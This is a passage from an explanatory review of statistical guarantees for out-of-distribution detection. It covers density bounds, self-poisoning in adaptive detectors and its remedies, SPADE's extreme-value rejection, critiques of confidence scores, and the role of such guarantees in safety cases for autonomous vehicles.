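The theorem gives an upper bound on the outliers' average score. Let $h_k$ be half the distance from the outliers' centre to $\mu_k$, the centre of class $k$. The bound is a sum over all classes, in which class $k$ contributes $e^{-h_k^2/2}$ plus the probability that an outlier lies more than $h_k$ from the outliers' centre. With one class, one dimension and centres 6 apart, the bound is 0.011 + 0.003 = 0.014, while normal inputs score 0.71 on average.

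The bound becomes uninformative in high dimensions. One of Morteza and Li's simulations has ten classes in 512 dimensions, with the outliers' centre 10 away from each class. Typical outliers lie about 22.6 from their own centre, so practically all are more than 5 away from it. The theorem limits the average score to 10.00004, but the score can never exceed 10. A second part of the theorem gives only an upper limit on the gap between the average scores of normal inputs and outliers, so it shows that detection becomes hard when the centres are close but does not prove that it succeeds when they are far apart. Neither part bounds an error rate.

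Morteza and Li treat flagging inputs with low in-distribution density as ideal, but this is not always the best rule, even for Gaussians, because the best rule depends on where the outliers are. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives an example with in-distribution inputs centred at 0 and outliers centred at 2, both with variance 1. An input at −3 has a very low in-distribution density, but it is still about 3,000 times as likely under that distribution as under the outlier distribution.

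### Detectors that keep learning

Some detectors add inputs to their reference data while in use. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) shows that this can go wrong when a detector with a growing collection of presumed outliers receives a batch of only normal inputs. The detector adds the strangest of them to the collection, which makes similar normal inputs look more like outliers, so it adds those too.

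If a share ρ of the collection is actually normal, the chance that the next addition is also normal is roughly a + bρ. For b below 1, ρ settles at a/(1 − b). Balachandran measured b at about 0.95, so even a = 0.045 eventually makes the collection 90% normal. When outliers were rare and arrived in bursts, detectors with these updates lost an average of 16.3 points of AUC compared with the same detectors without them.

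Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, compares each candidate only with a fixed reserve of normal data, not with the growing collection. It gives each candidate a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 for normal inputs, and admits the candidate only if the number is at least 10. By Markov's inequality, a normal input is admitted with probability at most 10%. This limit holds however polluted the collection is, and even if an attacker chooses the outliers. WARDEN does not detect outliers better than a detector that never updates, because it ranks inputs with the same fixed score.

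WARDEN also limits false alarms, which are normal inputs that the detector flags. Balachandran calls these false positives, but Meinke and colleagues use that term for accepted outliers. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that a new normal input is equally likely to take any rank among the reserve inputs. With 999 reserve inputs, a new normal input has a 10% chance of being among the 100 strangest of the 1,000. This guarantee does not limit how many outliers the detector accepts, so it complements Liu and colleagues' guarantee but cannot replace it.

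Exchangeability fails when normal data change. In Balachandran's tests, thresholds set on training data for a 10% false-alarm rate produced a rate of 19.4%. A second procedure, CDC, therefore sets the threshold on the incoming data. If at most 5% of these inputs are outliers, flagging no more than 9.5% of all inputs keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 10%, even if every flagged input is normal. In practice, CDC estimates the proportion of outliers and adds a margin for sampling error. It kept the false-alarm rate below 10% in all 1,695 settings tested where the data had changed, and made a median of 67% of the detections possible with labels.

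An impossibility theorem explains much of the loss. Suppose 5% of the inputs are outliers that look exactly like the strangest 10% of normal inputs. The outliers and the normal inputs they resemble make up 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14.5%, of the data. Without labels, nobody can distinguish this case from one where all the inputs are normal and 14.5% of them have become strange. To keep false alarms at 10% in the second case, a detector can flag at most 10/14.5 of the strange inputs, so it catches at most 69% of the outliers in the first case. Liu and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that the clean collection still represents the normal part of the mixture and that π has a known bound.

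### Outliers defined by their features

A guarantee can also come from the definition of an outlier. In *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples*, Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025) measure how far each training image's features lie from those of its neighbours in the same class. They fit an extreme value distribution, which is used to model rare events such as record floods, to the largest of these distances. Their system, SPADE, declines to classify an input whose distance is extreme for the predicted class. They define an outlier as an input that is extreme for every class, so SPADE rejects outliers whichever class the classifier predicts. The guarantee does not cover a chimpanzee image whose features lie among those of the dog images, because it does not count as an outlier under this definition.

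SPADE's theorem about attacks covers altered training images, not altered outliers, and assumes that the features have a Lipschitz constant L. Suppose that, with 95% probability, images of two classes have features at least 1.0 apart, and that SPADE rejects inputs whose distance exceeds 0.4. With 95% probability, an attacker who wants a false label then has to change the image by at least (1.0 − 0.4)/L, which is 0.06 for L = 10 and 0.0006 for L = 1,000. The theorem would guarantee nothing if the classes were closer together than the rejection distance, a possibility that Atienza and colleagues raise.

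### Whether low confidence is the right test

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* objects to using low confidence or distant features to find outliers. Low confidence means that a classifier does not clearly favour one label, and distant features mean that the network represents an input unlike its training data, but neither is the same as the input coming from a different distribution. In one test, a network trained to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. The features that separate cats from vehicles also fit dogs, so a feature-based detector separated the dogs from the in-distribution images with an AUC of only 53.7%.

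Confidence is an unreliable sign of whether an input is in-distribution. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier should have low confidence in any single label even though the photograph is in-distribution. Confidence-based scores separated such photographs from true outliers with an AUC of only about 60%. Outliers can also receive high confidence. Across 14 ImageNet models, detectors set to accept 95% of normal images also accepted over 60% of outliers on average, and this rate fell only slowly as model size increased.

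The objection applies most strongly to treating a GAUC as evidence that a system recognises outliers. Even a perfect proof about confidence cannot distinguish an ambiguous normal photograph from an outlier if both deserve low confidence. The objection applies less to ProoD's discriminator, which estimates the probability that an input is in-distribution. But the discriminator learns to estimate that probability from chosen outliers, and the example of the hamsters and mice shows how such an estimate can fail.

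Defenders of certificates can reply that low confidence is useful even when the input is not a true outlier. If a system acts only when its confidence exceeds 90%, a certified upper bound of 60% guarantees that it will not act on any input in the ball. This holds whether the centre is a true outlier, an ambiguous normal photograph or a training outlier that actually shows a dog. Not acting is reasonable in the first two cases. In the third, it makes the system less useful but does not cause a confident mistake.

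### What an assurance case would need

Before deploying an autonomous vehicle, its developers need to show that it is acceptably safe. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes the most widely used method, the safety case, which consists of documented evidence and a chain of arguments linking it to safety requirements for a stated operating environment. Engineers work out how each component could contribute to a hazard, derive requirements for that component, and have independent testers check the finished model against them.

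A certificate could support one such requirement, for example that slight sensor noise must not make the vehicle confident about an object it would otherwise reject. The safety case would also need to cover how often unfamiliar objects appear, how many the detector misses and what the vehicle does when it misses one. If a vehicle meets ten unfamiliar objects an hour and its detector misses 1% of them, it misses one every ten hours on average. A ball certificate provides neither the rate of encounters nor the miss rate. Hodge and colleagues list the frequency and extent of such departures from the designed conditions among the open problems.

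They also warn against reading detection scores as safety levels, since a system that works 99% of the time can still cause serious hazards. Not every outlier is dangerous. A vehicle built for Europe is not meant to operate among Chinese traffic signs, but it must handle a rare European sign even if the training data contain too few examples of it. A certificate of low confidence around the rare sign would prove that the classifier cannot confidently recognise a sign the vehicle has to obey.

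The evidence also has to stay valid after deployment, so the developers must monitor the vehicle, log violations and update the safety case. A certificate holds only for the weights it was computed from, and a detection rate estimated by Liu and colleagues' method must be estimated again from a new sample when the outliers change. Each alarm needs a planned response, such as calling a human operator or switching to a fallback mode with reduced performance. The developers must also show that this response is safe, because stopping abruptly on a motorway can be more dangerous than driving on.
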